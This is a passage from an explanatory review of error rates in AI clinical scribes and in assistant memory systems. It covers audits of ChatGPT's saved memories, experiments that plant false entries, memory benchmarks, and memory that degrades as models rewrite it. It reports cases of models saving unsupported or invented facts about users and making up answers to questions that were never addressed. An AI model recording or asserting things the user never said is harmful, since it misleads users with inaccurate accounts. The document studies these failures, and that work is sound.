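The doctors worked from memory, without a transcript, so they may have missed some errors. They were also volunteers, and the software has probably improved since 2024. But later tests with recorded or simulated consultations, which can be checked more strictly, found similar problems. Draper, Cox and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical AI Scribes in primary care*, compared the notes from seven products with checked transcripts of eight consultations and found that most errors were omissions. In *Evaluating the Usability, Technical Performance, and Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Scribes*, all six products tested left something out, and none was consistently free of errors.

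These error rates are hard to judge without comparable rates for clinicians. Clinicians also leave out a lot, as the study of surgical ward rounds found. One small trial in an outpatient clinic, *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology*, compared an AI note and a clinician's note for each of 18 appointments. The AI notes scored higher for thoroughness (4.56 compared with 3.94 out of 5) but slightly lower for accuracy (4.67 compared with 4.83). A one-point change on three notes could account for the difference in accuracy. The larger difference in thoroughness suggests that an AI scribe can leave things out and still omit less than a busy clinician.

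Even a perfect transcript can repeat an old error, because it includes the patient's mistaken beliefs. Source tracking will not connect the new entry to the old error, because the entry contains no copied text.

Errors can also spread after the clinician signs the note. Sorin and Klang (2026), in *AI Scribe Safety*, argue that researchers should follow errors through the record, because staff copy signed notes and other AI tools summarise them. *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations* reports a simulation of medication histories in which a scribe that used both video and sound got only 46 of 2,160 details wrong. In one of the 46, the scribe recorded a prawn allergy as no known allergies.

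## What do AI assistants write down about their users?

A clinician is supposed to check an AI scribe's draft before signing it, but a general-purpose assistant usually saves notes about its user without asking anyone. Two audits of ChatGPT accounts found that users had explicitly asked for only 4% to 5% of the entries in ChatGPT's memory.

### How ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini store memory

OpenAI has changed ChatGPT's memory feature twice since launching it in 2024. At first, the model wrote a list of "saved memories" during conversations, according to OpenAI's June 2026 announcement, *Dreaming*. In April 2025, OpenAI added a background process called dreaming, which goes through past chats and works out what to remember. A newer version of this process has been replacing the list since June 2026. ChatGPT now updates its memory continually and can draw on chats, uploaded files, and connected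 apps such as Gmail, according to OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT*.

OpenAI made the change partly because saved memories go stale. With dreaming, "You're going to Singapore in July" should become "You went to Singapore in July 2026" once the trip is over. But if the user cancelled the trip and never mentioned it, the update would turn a plan into a false statement about the past. Copied notes similarly made a planned dose of heparin look like one the patient was getting.

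Claude's memory used to be a summary that the system rewrote every 24 hours. Since August 2026, the model has instead saved short files on separate topics while the user chats, as Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* explains. By default, Claude does not store sensitive topics such as health or religion. This prevents some false entries about illness, but Claude also won't remember a real gluten allergy unless the user changes the setting.

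Gemini keeps instructions that users ask it to save, and it generates "personalised insights" from their past chats, according to Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*. It may use sensitive information from those chats.

| | ChatGPT | Claude | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| What leads to a new entry | The background process finds something useful, or the user asks | The model saves a topic during a chat, or the user asks | The system generates insights from past chats, or the user asks |
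| What the user can see | A summary that may leave things out | Every stored topic | A summary |
| How the user can correct it | Edit the summary or tell ChatGPT | Edit the topic or tell Claude | Edit the summary |
| What happens when the user deletes a chat | A saved memory from it can remain | Entries from it remain | Gemini stops using that chat to personalise replies |

ChatGPT may use details about a user that its summary page leaves out. OpenAI says the page can omit details that are less relevant or "unsuitable for the summary". A user could read the whole page, find nothing wrong, and still get an answer based on a false detail about them. ChatGPT sometimes lists the sources of a personalised answer below it, which would help to trace the mistake, but this list may also be incomplete. Gemini has a similar label for saved information, and Google's *Save info and reference past chats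 in Gemini Apps* warns that the label occasionally appears by mistake.

Users can also move memories from one company's assistant to another. Google's *Make the switch* describes how to bring memories from another assistant into Gemini, and Claude has an experimental import feature. A false entry could move with the rest, like a disproved allergy that a patient reports to a new hospital. Correcting the entry in the old assistant would not correct the imported copy.

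### Can a memory outlast the chat it came from?

In both ChatGPT and Claude, a memory can remain after the chat it came from is deleted. *One tap deletes a chatbot conversation* (Rojas, 2026), a news article from November, reported this about ChatGPT, but OpenAI's help pages do not support its headline's claim that the memory summary can survive "for 30 more days".

OpenAI may keep logs of a saved memory for up to 30 days after the user deletes it. If the user turns off the setting that lets ChatGPT refer to past chats, OpenAI schedules what it remembered from them for deletion within 30 days. Neither rule limits how long a memory can last after the user deletes only the chat. A saved memory stays until the user deletes it, according to another OpenAI help page, so it could last for years. OpenAI gives no fixed period for the newer summary, but lists it among the places that users need to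 clear separately.

Deleting a saved memory leaves the original chat in place, and OpenAI tells users who want to remove a fact to delete both. If someone turns memory off and later turns it on again, ChatGPT may create new memories from the old chats, including any mistakes.

ChatGPT also offers a "Don't mention this again" option, which makes it less likely to bring the subject up but does not delete the source. Someone who wants to correct a mistake should use the correction field instead.

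Under Claude's old design, the system removed deleted conversations from the summary, usually within a day, according to an August 2026 version of Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*. According to the current version of that page, entries remain after the user deletes the conversation behind them. Users can delete each entry separately, but only if they know it exists.

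An entry is also harder to check once its chat has been deleted. The "PE" mistake was discovered because an emergency physician could still find the original note. If a user deletes the only conversation an entry was based on, nobody can check whether the entry came from a joke, a question about a friend or a misunderstanding by the model.

### Who decides what ChatGPT remembers?

Outside researchers have studied ChatGPT's saved memories using data that users exported and donated. For *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, researchers collected data from 80 regular users, mostly in Europe and the United States. They found 2,050 memory entries across 65 of the accounts, an average of about 32 each.

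To see whether the user or the system had started each entry, the researchers searched the user's preceding message for words such as "remember", "store" and "forget". Only 84 messages (4%) contained an explicit request, so by this measure the system had started the other 96% of entries.

In a larger audit, *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, Zaman and Hoque (2026) found almost the same proportion, classing 95% of memory updates as automatic. The audit covered 7,051 updates from 766 users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, up to February 2026. The search included phrases in Portuguese, Hindi and Urdu and allowed for misspellings.

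Both methods would miss a request that used none of the listed words, such as "for future reference, I'm left-handed". An "automatic" entry may still be wanted, since many people leave memory on to avoid dictating every entry. But the results are hard to reconcile with OpenAI's account in *Dreaming*, which says saved memories relied on "strong cues" and gives an instruction to remember as its example. Most of the time, the cue must have been something else, perhaps just a sentence about the user.

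In the European and American data, GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that the researchers used to classify the entries ChatGPT kept, found psychological content in 52% of them. Of these psychological entries, 73% recorded ordinary preferences and goals, and only 14% recorded emotions, for example that a user had been "feeling lonely at times". Entries about feelings and momentary perceptions, which go out of date fastest, made up roughly a tenth of all entries.

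### What "84% grounded" means

According to the summary of *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, 84% of memories are directly grounded in what the user said. This figure is the average share of an entry's words that also appear in a body of text about the user, so it doesn't mean that ChatGPT made up the other 16% of memories.

The result depended heavily on which text the researchers used for comparison. When they used only the message that triggered the entry, the average match was 47%. Adding the user's earlier messages in the same conversation raised it to 63%, and adding memories from that conversation raised it to 70%. It reached 84% only when they included memories from the user's earlier conversations.

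The researchers suggest that old memories may influence new ones. That is plausible, and it would matter for errors because a new entry that repeats an old false one would count as well grounded. But a longer text also contains more words that can match by chance. For instance, many entries begin with "User", so earlier entries will match a new one on that word regardless of its content.

Matching words can't show whether a statement is right, either. If a user writes "my sister is a nurse and I teach", the entry "User is a nurse" could get a perfect score as long as an earlier memory contains the word "User".

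In a more informative test, GPT-4o judged whether each entry followed from the conversation and earlier memories. It rated 77% as directly stated or paraphrased, 14% as logically inferred, 5% as weakly supported and 4% as unsupported. Two of the researchers checked 50 entries and agreed with the model about 94% of the time.

In the examples, ChatGPT's notes went beyond what users wrote. One user asked for cheap meals that would give them more energy, and ChatGPT saved that they wanted to improve their energy levels by adjusting their diet. GPT-4o classified this as a logical inference. Another user wrote "Give me bands like Nirvana", and ChatGPT saved "User likes Nirvana". GPT-4o rated this as weakly supported, since the user might have been choosing music for someone else.

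In a third case, a user asked ChatGPT to give someone, apparently a fictional character, a more interesting job. ChatGPT then recorded that this person was now a creative director for a sustainable fashion brand. The user's message did not mention that job, so the model had probably invented it and saved its own suggestion. In a later chat, nothing in the entry would show that the person was fictional.

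If 9% of entries are weakly supported or unsupported, that would be about three per user. The true number may be lower, because some entries came from uploaded files that GPT-4o could not see. For example, one user uploaded a file and asked for a cover letter, and ChatGPT saved the user's name. GPT-4o rated this entry as unsupported, although the name may well have been in the file.

### How much of the memory is about health?

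Zaman and Hoque report that 41% of the memory updates they studied contained health disclosures, but most of these were not about health in the usual sense. They used Llama 3.3, an open model made by Meta, to categorise the updates. Of the 2,899 it labelled as health disclosures, 62% were in a category for age, gender and occupation, and another 17% were about habits such as diet, exercise and sleep. Symptoms accounted for 125 updates, and stigmatised conditions, such as mental illness or HIV, for 135.

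The same model also gave each update a privacy risk score, with the lowest score meant for updates that contained no personal health data. It gave 82% of the updates that score. By that measure, 18% contained health information, less than half the headline figure. The lower figure is probably closer to the share that most readers would say contained health information, because a person's job reveals little about their health.

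Zaman and Hoque also argue that ChatGPT records temporary symptoms as permanent traits. Their examples include "User experiences a persistent dry cough", which would be out of date as soon as the cough cleared up. The researchers replaced identifying details with invented ones, so the examples show how the entries are worded rather than the exact facts. They did not count how often ChatGPT recorded symptoms this way or check whether the symptoms had passed.

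Their counts don't support their further claim that memory keeps a disproportionate share of high-risk diagnostic information. About 3.6% of both the conversations and the memory updates had a high or extreme risk score. Symptoms made up 16% of the health disclosures in conversations but only 4% of those in memory, so ChatGPT seems, if anything, to have been less likely to store symptoms than other health disclosures. The comparison is rough because the model assigned only one category to each item, even if a conversation covered several subjects.

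The audit may also have attributed other people's symptoms or drugs to the user, an error any memory system could make. It instructed Llama to assume that a symptom or drug belonged to the user unless the user explicitly said otherwise, so a parent who asked about "a fever of 39 and a rash" without mentioning the child would have counted as the patient. Zaman and Hoque checked 200 of the model's decisions and found 94% correct, but they compared its labels with the text, not with anyone's medical history.

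Both audits cover the older list of saved memories. Zaman and Hoque report that by September 2026 ChatGPT no longer used that list by default, and that its data exports no longer seemed to include the memory entries. If so, researchers can't repeat these audits in the same way on the current system, and it isn't clear whether the current system's memories are better or worse grounded than the old ones.

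### Why a grounded entry can be false

People say many things to an assistant that are not true of them, or are true only for a short time. In these invented examples, that would be hard to tell from the conversation alone.

| What the user wrote | Memory entry | What was really the case |
|---|---|---|
| "I'm allergic to peanuts. What can I order at a Thai restaurant?" | User is allergic to peanuts | He was asking for a friend and typed the question as she had put it |
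| "I'm retiring next month, I've had enough of this spreadsheet" | User plans to retire next month | He was joking |
| "I've gone vegan" | User is vegan | He gave up after nine days |
| "I can't sleep and I've got a cough" | User has a cough and trouble sleeping | He had a cold, which lasted a week |

The peanut entry is about the wrong person, and the retirement entry was false when the model wrote it. The other two were true at first but became outdated. Someone who compared any of the four entries with the message it came from would find support for it. Only the user or a source outside the conversation could show that it was wrong.

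Attributing a claim to the user can help a little. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* quotes an entry that reads "User describes their hair as looking like a basket of bananas". The entry records only the user's description, so it can be accurate even though the hair didn't look like that. Attribution helps less with a peanut allergy, because an assistant that reads "User says they are allergic to peanuts" will probably avoid peanuts anyway. It should, since a real allergy can be dangerous.

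The researchers in both audits had the conversations but no reference standard for the facts in them, and they did not ask users whether their entries were true. The audits therefore show how faithfully ChatGPT recorded what people wrote, but not how accurately the entries described them. This is like checking a doctor's note against a recording of the appointment without finding out whether the patient remembered the drug's name correctly.

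### Do users check what the assistant has stored?

The evidence on how often people open, understand or correct their stored memory is mostly indirect. In *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, 25 of the 80 participants explicitly asked ChatGPT to update its memory at least once. That count came from a keyword search that covered requests to save something as well as requests to forget it, so explicit corrections made in this way must have been rare. The search would have missed a correction such as "actually, I moved to Leeds", and it did not cover changes that people made on the settings page.

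Many users may not know that there is anything to correct. Zaman and Hoque write, citing research published in 2024, that most people assume sensitive information stays within the chat where they shared it. ChatGPT's memory launched that same year, so people may understand the feature better now. When Zaman and Hoque tried ChatGPT themselves, it did not show its "memory updated" notice every time it saved something.

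The average of 32 saved memories would take a few minutes to read, far less time than a typical hospital chart, so length is probably not the main obstacle to checking them. Users also know far more about their own lives than a new doctor knows about a patient, so they would probably recognise most false entries immediately if they looked.

Users who notice a mistake may still leave it uncorrected. They can edit an entry without anyone's permission, but correcting a wrong entry about a favourite band may not seem worth the effort, and they may not foresee which entries will affect later answers.

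It would be useful to know how many users open the memory page each month, how many change something there, and whether they are correcting a mistake or removing something private. An employer that provides Claude to its staff could not get this from its audit logs, because Anthropic does not log individual members' edits to memory. AI companies are better placed to measure it.

### Entries without a human author

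A clinician who signs a note takes responsibility for it, even if an AI scribe or a template supplied most of the text. The signature gives later readers someone to ask and gives the clinician a professional reason to be careful. It doesn't prove that the clinician read every line, and the amount of outdated copied text in signed notes suggests that many don't.

Most memory entries have no such person behind them. The user supplies some of the facts, but the model chooses which ones to keep and how to word them, then saves the entry without waiting for approval. Even a user who says "remember this" may not see the final wording.

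Claude comes closest to asking users to check its notes when it saves notes on sensitive topics. If a user has allowed it to do so, a notice appears each time it saves one, so that the user can review it. The note takes effect whether or not the user responds. Notes on ordinary topics, such as the user's job or the people in their life, don't trigger this notice.

It is risky to treat an old, unedited entry as confirmed by the user, because the entry looks the same whether the user read it and agreed or never opened the page.

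## How does a false memory affect later answers?

A false memory entry does no harm until the software retrieves it and the model relies on it. Even then, the answer may be right if another entry contains the correct fact. Researchers who plant an error can measure how often it leads to a wrong answer, because they know what the memory should contain. The audits of ChatGPT accounts had no such reference standard.

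### One error, two routes

Xiao and colleagues created 144 simulated conversations of 15 turns, each consisting of a question and the assistant's reply. At turn 3, they replaced the reply with either a correct version or a false one. The two versions differed, as far as possible, in only one statement about the user, such as a preference or a plan. They then tracked the error through the remaining 12 turns.

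A false reply can affect later answers through the stored memory or through the user's next question. To separate these two routes, the researchers ran each conversation four times, sending the false reply to only the software that writes the memory, only the model that plays the user, both, or neither. Each version of the conversation then continued on its own.

Let *N*, *M*, *Q* and *B* be the share of conversations that contain the error a given number of turns later, when it entered by neither route, through memory only, through the question only, or by both. The effects are then:

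- total effect = *B* − *N*
- memory effect = *M* − *N*
- question effect = *Q* − *N*
- interaction = *B* − *M* − *Q* + *N*

Subtracting *N* removes mistakes the model would have made anyway. The interaction is the total effect minus the memory and question effects. Suppose *N* is 2%, *M* is 50%, *Q* is 30% and *B* is 60%. The total effect is 58 percentage points, the memory effect 48 and the question effect 28, so the interaction is −18 points. It is negative because the memory or the question alone is often enough to produce the wrong answer, so the other adds little. The interactions that Xiao and colleagues measured were mostly negative or close to zero.

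The error's total effect on ordinary replies was 58 points in one model and 64 in the other after one turn, and 4 and 7 points after twelve turns. The effect shrank partly because the conversation had moved on to other subjects. On direct questions about the false fact, the effect was 94 and 77 points after one turn, and it faded more slowly.

They also measured how strongly each model favoured the false answer over the correct one, even when it gave neither answer. One turn after the error, the odds had shifted towards the false answer by a factor of about 6.6 per token (a word or part of a word) in one model and 3.1 in the other.

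The memory route had more influence than the question route on the stored error, the answers to direct questions and the models' underlying preference. The question route mattered mainly when later questions returned to the subject. The type of fact also had an effect, but it varied by model, with false preferences lasting longest in one and false plans in the other.

These figures may not apply to the assistants most people use. Both models have about seven billion parameters, far fewer than the leading ones. A third model played the users, and real users may behave differently. They will probably object if an assistant gets their job wrong, but may believe a false answer about a drug for months. The third model also judged which texts contained the error. A different judge found fewer errors, though they faded in much the same way.

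The study included only conversations in which the false reply had put the error into memory and the correct reply had not. That left 125 conversations for one model and 120 for the other. The results therefore show what happens after an error enters memory, but not how often an assistant's mistakes enter it.

### Why separate entries keep an error longer

In the main experiment, the model rewrote a running summary of the conversation after every turn. Xiao and colleagues compared this with a system that saves each turn as a separate entry and retrieves the three entries whose wording best matches the current question. The error gradually disappeared from the rewritten summary but remained in the separate entries for most or all of the conversation.

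Each time a model rewrites its notes, it may drop a false statement, either because it detects the error or to make room for newer information. A false statement stored as a separate entry, which is never rewritten, stays until somebody deletes it.

Rewriting can also drop true statements as easily as false ones and add new errors, so it isn't necessarily safer overall. In *BioMem* (2026), the share of entries with unsupported content rose from 12% to 44% on one clinical task as a system kept revising them, but stayed below 2% on two others.

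The comparison also covers only what the system stores. A false entry has no effect on answers until the software retrieves it, which can happen much later if a question uses the same words. Similarly, the misread "PE" did not affect the patient's care until an emergency visit years later.

### Correcting the memory or the conversation

Xiao and colleagues then tested the effect of correcting the error soon after it enters. Just before the third turn after the error, they restored the correct version of the conversation, the memory or both. They used one of the two models, with the rewritten summary, and asked directly about the false fact in the following turns.

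| What they restored | Average remaining effect | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 17.8 points | |
| The conversation | 12.9 points | 27.5% |
| The memory | 5.3 points | 70.2% |
| Both | 0.3 points | 98.3% |

Correcting the memory helped most, but some of the effect remained because the model could still read the false statement in the conversation and might save it again. This is a good reason to follow OpenAI's advice to delete both a saved memory and the chat it came from.

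Corrections will probably work less well in real use. The researchers had an error-free version of each conversation and knew exactly when the error had entered. A user who notices a wrong answer doesn't know where the mistake began or which later entries depend on it.

### Where do wrong answers begin?

Jiang and colleagues tested their assistant on Mem-Gallery, a set of 1,711 questions about long conversations that include images. The assistant, which ran on a small model with four billion parameters, answered 467 questions incorrectly. For each one, they replaced the output of one stage at a time with a correct version and checked whether the final answer became right. This identified the source of 394 failures.

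Of the failures that the researchers could trace, 34% began at retrieval, 18% when the model wrote an entry, and 10% when it updated one. The other 38% began at the answer stage, where the model misread correct entries or made up an answer to a question that the conversation never addressed. Faulty entries therefore caused 28% of these failures, and some of those entries were incomplete rather than false.

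How often mistakes occur at each stage depends on how a system stores its memory. In *MemTrace*, Deng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) recorded every operation in four systems so they could follow a fact from the original message to the answer. Annotators then found the first decisive mistake in each of 160 failures, 40 from each system. One system stored the raw conversation in chunks, so it could not lose or distort anything while writing, but it often failed to retrieve the right chunk.

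Mem0, which extracts short facts from conversations and can later revise them, had more kinds of error. An automatic analysis found that it tended to keep general information about the user and lose details. It also sometimes changed an entry's date during an update without changing the text. This could make a stale entry look recent, much as when a clinician copies an old examination into today's note.

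The annotators also found 67 apparent failures caused by flaws in the test, such as a wrong reference answer. That is about two for every five genuine failures. Scores on such tests may therefore make memory systems look worse than they are.

Using LoCoMo, another test based on long conversations, *MemGuard* (Ha, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found that different kinds of wrong answer tend to begin at different stages. When the conversation contained the answer but the model got it wrong, 63.8% of the errors began when memories were retrieved. When the conversation did not contain the answer but the model gave one anyway, 97.7% of the errors began when memories were written.

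Bad entries can make an unanswerable question look answerable. Ha and colleagues give the example of a user who mentions that a friend took ibuprofen and the friend's headache improved. The model saves "Ibuprofen is effective for headaches" and leaves out that the drug can trigger symptoms in people with asthma. When the user later asks whether to take ibuprofen, the model can use the entry to give a confident answer, although one friend's experience is weak evidence that the drug is safe for this user.

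### How often do memory systems write false entries?

In *HaluMem*, Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025) ran the most detailed test of the writing stage. They generated long conversations for 20 invented users and listed about 15,000 facts that a memory system should record. After each session, they compared the system's new entries with the list. Human annotators checked more than half of the sessions in the shorter of the test's two versions and rated 95.7% correct.

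None of the five systems with results for this stage scored above 62% for the accuracy of its entries. Mem0's figures suggest that the systems were fairly reliable about the facts on the researchers' list but also saved many other statements with little support. Mem0 wrote 16,291 entries in the shorter version, with an overall score of 61%. The 10,556 entries that matched a fact on the list scored 86%, so the other 5,735 must have averaged only about 14%.

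Some of the false entries came from the assistant, which sometimes said something untrue about the user that the user neither confirmed nor denied. The systems saved between 19% and 55% of these statements. Memobase saved the fewest, but it also recorded only 15% of the facts it should have, so it may have avoided these errors mainly by saving very little.

Most of the systems missed more than half of the memory updates they should have made, though they rarely made a false change (under 2% of the required updates). A missed update can leave a stale entry, such as an old job title. In other cases, the system had never recorded the original fact, so it had no entry to update.

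MemOS did best on most of these measures, and several of the test's creators, including Chen and Niu, also helped develop MemOS. Newer systems have improved on some of the results. Ha and colleagues report 89.5% accuracy for entries written by their system, although they used a different model and judge. In a smaller comparison with the original model, their system scored 74.5%, still well above the earlier systems.

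More accurate entries did not necessarily lead to better answers. Ha and colleagues' system answered 59.5% of the questions correctly, compared with 67.2% for MemOS. Ha and colleagues used a weaker model to write the answers, which may explain some of the difference.

In *Memory Is a Derivation*, Liu and Zhao (2026) applied a stricter standard to 400 entries that two systems had written about artificial conversations. They counted an entry as supported only if the earlier conversation supported its full meaning, including any dates, causes and uncertainty. By this measure, 17% to 21% of the entries were unsupported. The true share may be somewhat lower, because the search for evidence covered only part of each conversation.

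In one case, a user hoped to set up a sports academy and, separately, described her friends as supportive. The system recorded that she was already building the academy and that her friends supported the project. The entry is false, although each part has some basis in the conversation.

Liu and Zhao tested whether a second model could catch unsupported entries before they were saved. The three models they tried let through between 59% and 89% of these entries, depending on the model and on how much evidence it saw.

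These tests, too, mostly check whether entries are grounded, not whether they are true. In one example from *MemFail* (2026), a user claims that swallowed watermelon seeds grow into watermelons in the stomach. When the user later asks about this, the assistant finds no entry for the claim and correctly answers that the seeds don't grow there. The test counts this as a storage failure because the system should have kept what the user told it.

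### Wrong facts and missing facts

Jiang and colleagues measured how much damage a bad entry does by planting errors in a larger version of their system, with a 30-billion-parameter model. They chose questions the system had answered correctly and edited the entries those answers depended on. They then replayed the rest of the conversation, including any later merges, and asked the questions again.

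Any edit can change a model's answer, even if it leaves the facts intact. The researchers therefore repeated each test of a written or updated entry with a harmless edit, usually reordering its sentences.

| Planted error | Cases | Wrong answers after the error | Wrong answers after a harmless edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong fact in an entry | 133 | 45% | 2% |
| Fact missing from an entry | 130 | 28% | 3% |
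| Fact lost when entries merged | 11 | 45% | 0% |
| Image details missing | 12 | 50% | 0% |
| Image described as something else | 12 | 33% | 0% |
| Right entry not retrieved | 289 | 45% | Not tested |

A wrong fact increased the share of wrong answers by 43 percentage points, compared with 25 for a missing fact. The results for merged entries and images rest on very few cases. The memory errors themselves caused most of the wrong answers. When the researchers restored only the planted fact at the end, 209 of the 267 wrong answers became right, and most of the others were due to chance.

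By the end of the conversation, 80% of the wrong facts were still in memory. When they led to a wrong answer, the model quoted the altered entry as evidence 97% of the time. If an assistant shows its sources, a user who knows the truth could find the bad entry more easily, but a user who doesn't may take the citation as confirmation.

Liu and Zhao found much larger effects. Distorting an entry increased wrong answers by 84 to 93 points, and removing a correct entry increased them by 93 to 99.5 points. They gave the model the entry directly and, in the test of missing entries, asked questions it could not answer without the entry. In Jiang and colleagues' experiment, the software first had to retrieve the entry, and other entries could contradict it. The larger figures probably reflect an entry's effect when nothing else can correct or replace it.

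Both experiments suggest that deleting a false entry only partly fixes the problem. An assistant without the fact may say it doesn't know, which is safer than a confident mistake, but it still can't help. *StateWise* (2026) likewise found, across 150 tasks, that removing a corrupted entry reduced the harm agents did, but they completed far fewer tasks than agents that had the correct entry.

### When another entry holds the right fact

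The damage depended mostly on whether the system could find the correct fact elsewhere. A planted wrong fact increased the share of wrong answers by 68 percentage points when no other entry or image contained the correct one, but by only 10 points when one did. When the fact was missing rather than wrong, the increases were 59 and 5 points, respectively.

The comparison is partly circular because Jiang and colleagues grouped cases by whether the system could still answer the question correctly right after the edit. Cases in which the error had no immediate effect therefore went into the protected group by definition. The experiment does show that this protection usually lasted until the end of the conversation, after later merges and another round of retrieval. It was also common, with 44% of the planted wrong facts having such a backup.

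A backup helps only if the software retrieves it, just as the nurses' notes could help the injured motorcyclist only if his doctors read them. An assistant that retrieves three entries may miss a fourth that contradicts them.

The backup must also be independent of the error. Jiang and colleagues planted one error at a time, so the other entries were still correct. In practice, several entries may come from the same mistake, as *When Not to Write Memory* (2026) points out about agents that share information. If five agents report the same thing, they may have found it separately or may all be repeating one stale note.

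### Can an assistant repair its own memory?

Jiang and colleagues designed a method, MemDoctor, that lets a model check its memory after each answer. Nobody tells the model whether the answer was right. It first lists up to four facts that the question requires, then looks for them in this order:

1. It checks the entries it has just read. If they contain the facts but support a different answer, it answers again.
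2. It searches entries that ranked too low for retrieval.
3. It looks at earlier versions of the entries, in case an update removed the fact.
4. If it still can't find the fact, it rewrites the entry from the raw log.

The model must point to the text or image that contains each fact, and the software checks that it is there. The process can run up to three times per question.

In one test, the researchers removed the figure from an entry about how much a well-placed warehouse can shorten delivery times, leaving only "by a significant amount", and the assistant repeated this phrase. At first, the model detected no error because its answer matched the entry. A separate check found that the entry gave no specific amount, so the software had the model rewrite it from the original conversation, which gave the figure as 20–40%. The repair was possible only because the system had kept that conversation.

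Checking the stages separately seems to matter. An earlier version used the model to diagnose the faulty stage from the whole history at once. The model chose the answer stage as the faulty one in 74% of cases, and its repairs worked no better than answering again.

With the small model, MemDoctor increased accuracy on Mem-Gallery from 72.7% to 75.6%. It corrected 94 of the 467 wrong answers but made 44 of the 1,244 right ones wrong. Accuracy fell by 4.3 points on questions whose answers were not in the conversation, because the model replaced some correct refusals with answers. On a second test, MemLens, accuracy rose from 51.8% to 55.4%, with 10 answers corrected and 3 made wrong.

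The gains did not always depend on finding the source of the error. Adding MemDoctor to another memory system, A-Mem, increased accuracy on Mem-Gallery by 1.5 points. A simpler method, which rewords the search and answers again without changing the memory, increased it by 2.0 points. MemDoctor did better in the other three such comparisons.

The researchers discarded every repair before the next question, so it is unknown whether repairs would make a memory more accurate over months of use or whether bad repairs would accumulate.

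Deng and colleagues tried to correct the instructions that tell a system how to write and retrieve entries, instead of the entries. Their software first tries to trace each failure to a particular operation. Even when it was given the correct answer and used GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model released in 2026, the best version identified the exact operation in only 46% of cases.

Imperfect tracing was still useful. When Deng and colleagues used it to decide which of Mem0's instructions to rewrite, the system's LoCoMo score rose from 59.1% to 66.7%. When they rewrote the instructions without tracing the failures, the score fell to 44.7%. They tested this on only one system and one set of conversations.

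Wrong facts are the hardest errors for MemDoctor to find. Without feedback, the model detected no error in two-thirds of the cases where a wrong fact had led to a wrong answer. When the researchers told it that its answer was wrong, it usually attributed the mistake to its own reasoning first, because the entry seemed to support the answer. If every entry and every earlier version says that a man takes a blood thinner, searching the memory won't show that he doesn't, and someone would have to check his prescriptions.

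## Does agent memory get worse as it is rewritten and grows?

In most of the experiments above, researchers planted the wrong fact in memory. Memory can also get worse in ordinary use, for two reasons. A model may lose or distort information each time it rewrites its notes, and the model has more irrelevant text to read and act on as its memory grows. The evidence is stronger for harm from rewriting than for harm from growth.

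### Nineteen puzzles a model could already solve

In *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested rewriting on puzzles that require working out the rule that turns one coloured grid into another. They chose 19 puzzles that GPT-5.4 had solved without memory, then gave the model correct solutions to those puzzles and had it turn them into general lessons for later use.

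After writing its lessons from all the solutions at once, the model still solved at least 18 of the 19 puzzles. When it instead updated the lessons after every puzzle and went through the set ten times, it solved only 10 of the 19 (52.6%). The abstract gives the failure rate as 54%, but 9 failures out of 19 is 47%.

The drop from 100% exaggerates the damage because the researchers picked puzzles the model had already solved, and a model that solves a puzzle once may fail the next time even without a memory. When they later repeated the experiment ten times, accuracy averaged 70.0% with lessons written in one pass and 55.8% with lessons updated after every puzzle. This 14-point gap is a better estimate of the harm from repeated updating, and it is too large to be chance. Lessons written in one pass may also do some harm, but it is hard to know how much without repeated runs of the same 19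 puzzles with no memory.

On a larger set of 33 puzzles, GPT-5.4 without a memory solved every puzzle at least once in ten runs, and 58.5% of its attempts succeeded. After one round of memory updates, the success rate was 55.1%, but there were now 11 puzzles the model never solved. It must therefore have succeeded in about 83% of its attempts at the other 22. The overall rate changed little because the lessons made the model more reliable on most of the puzzles but unable to solve the rest. After ten rounds, the rate had fallen to 38.5%.

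### Which part of an update does the damage?

Zhang and colleagues then restricted how the model could update its memory. GPT-5.4 went through 400 solved puzzles one at a time, and the researchers measured how much the resulting memory helped with new puzzles.

| What the model could do at each update | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Rewrite old lessons | 43.2% |
| Add lessons while seeing the old ones | 50.0% |
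| Add and delete lessons, but not rewrite them | 64.0% |
| Add lessons without seeing the old ones | 70.0% |
| Keep the solved puzzles themselves (raw logs) | 76.6% |

The model scored 38.6% with no memory, so even the worst method helped slightly. But the rewritten memory had scored 51.8% at step 100, so 300 more correct solutions made it less useful.

The figures do not clearly support Zhang and colleagues' claim that rewriting in place is the most damaging single step. Forbidding rewriting while still allowing deletion gained about 21 points, but hiding the old lessons from a model that could only add new ones gained 20. When a model can see its earlier lessons, a mistake in one can influence the next. The three restricted methods also seem to have been run only once each, so differences of a few points mean little.

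No method matched the raw logs, probably in part because some information was lost when the model first turned a solution into a lesson. The remaining gap may instead come from the usefulness of the working program code in those logs, since logs in ordinary language scored 70.4%, about the same as the best lessons.

Hiding the old lessons also isn't practical for long, because the model repeated lessons it could not tell it had already written down. When it received eight puzzles at a time, its memory grew to almost five times as many entries as that of a model that could see the old lessons, and eventually no longer fit in the prompt.

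Updating less often helped. The rewritten memory scored 59.0% when the model received 32 puzzles per update and 43.2% when it received one. Letting the model decide when to write lessons made no consistent difference in the repeated runs. Compared with requiring lessons at every update, it led to somewhat higher scores when puzzles came one at a time and somewhat lower scores when they came in batches of 8 or 32.

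### How lessons go wrong

The researchers found three kinds of fault in the lessons. One is wrong grouping, in which the model combines experiences that have little in common. The puzzles came in six types, and a model that had to write lessons at every step often merged examples of different types. It could tell the types apart, since it eventually collected some examples of each when it was free to keep the originals.

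Lessons can also lose the conditions under which they apply. In a simulated household, lessons about picking up an object and putting it somewhere misled the agent when it had to clean the object first. When an agent kept a single memory across 15 different science tasks, overgeneral entries built up about five times as fast as in memories written for one task at a time, as judged by another model.

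The third fault is overfitting, in which a lesson fits the examples too closely. After seeing many puzzles of a single type, the model still solved exact repeats but failed on simple variations. One entry in a science memory was advice to use a lighter on a marshmallow "when boiling is not possible", which seems to be a detail of one experiment turned into a rule.

A single bad lesson can greatly hurt an agent's performance. In a simulated online shop, one memory entry led the agent to keep clicking "Next" instead of buying the product, and deleting it raised the agent's success rate.

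### Do stronger models avoid the decline?

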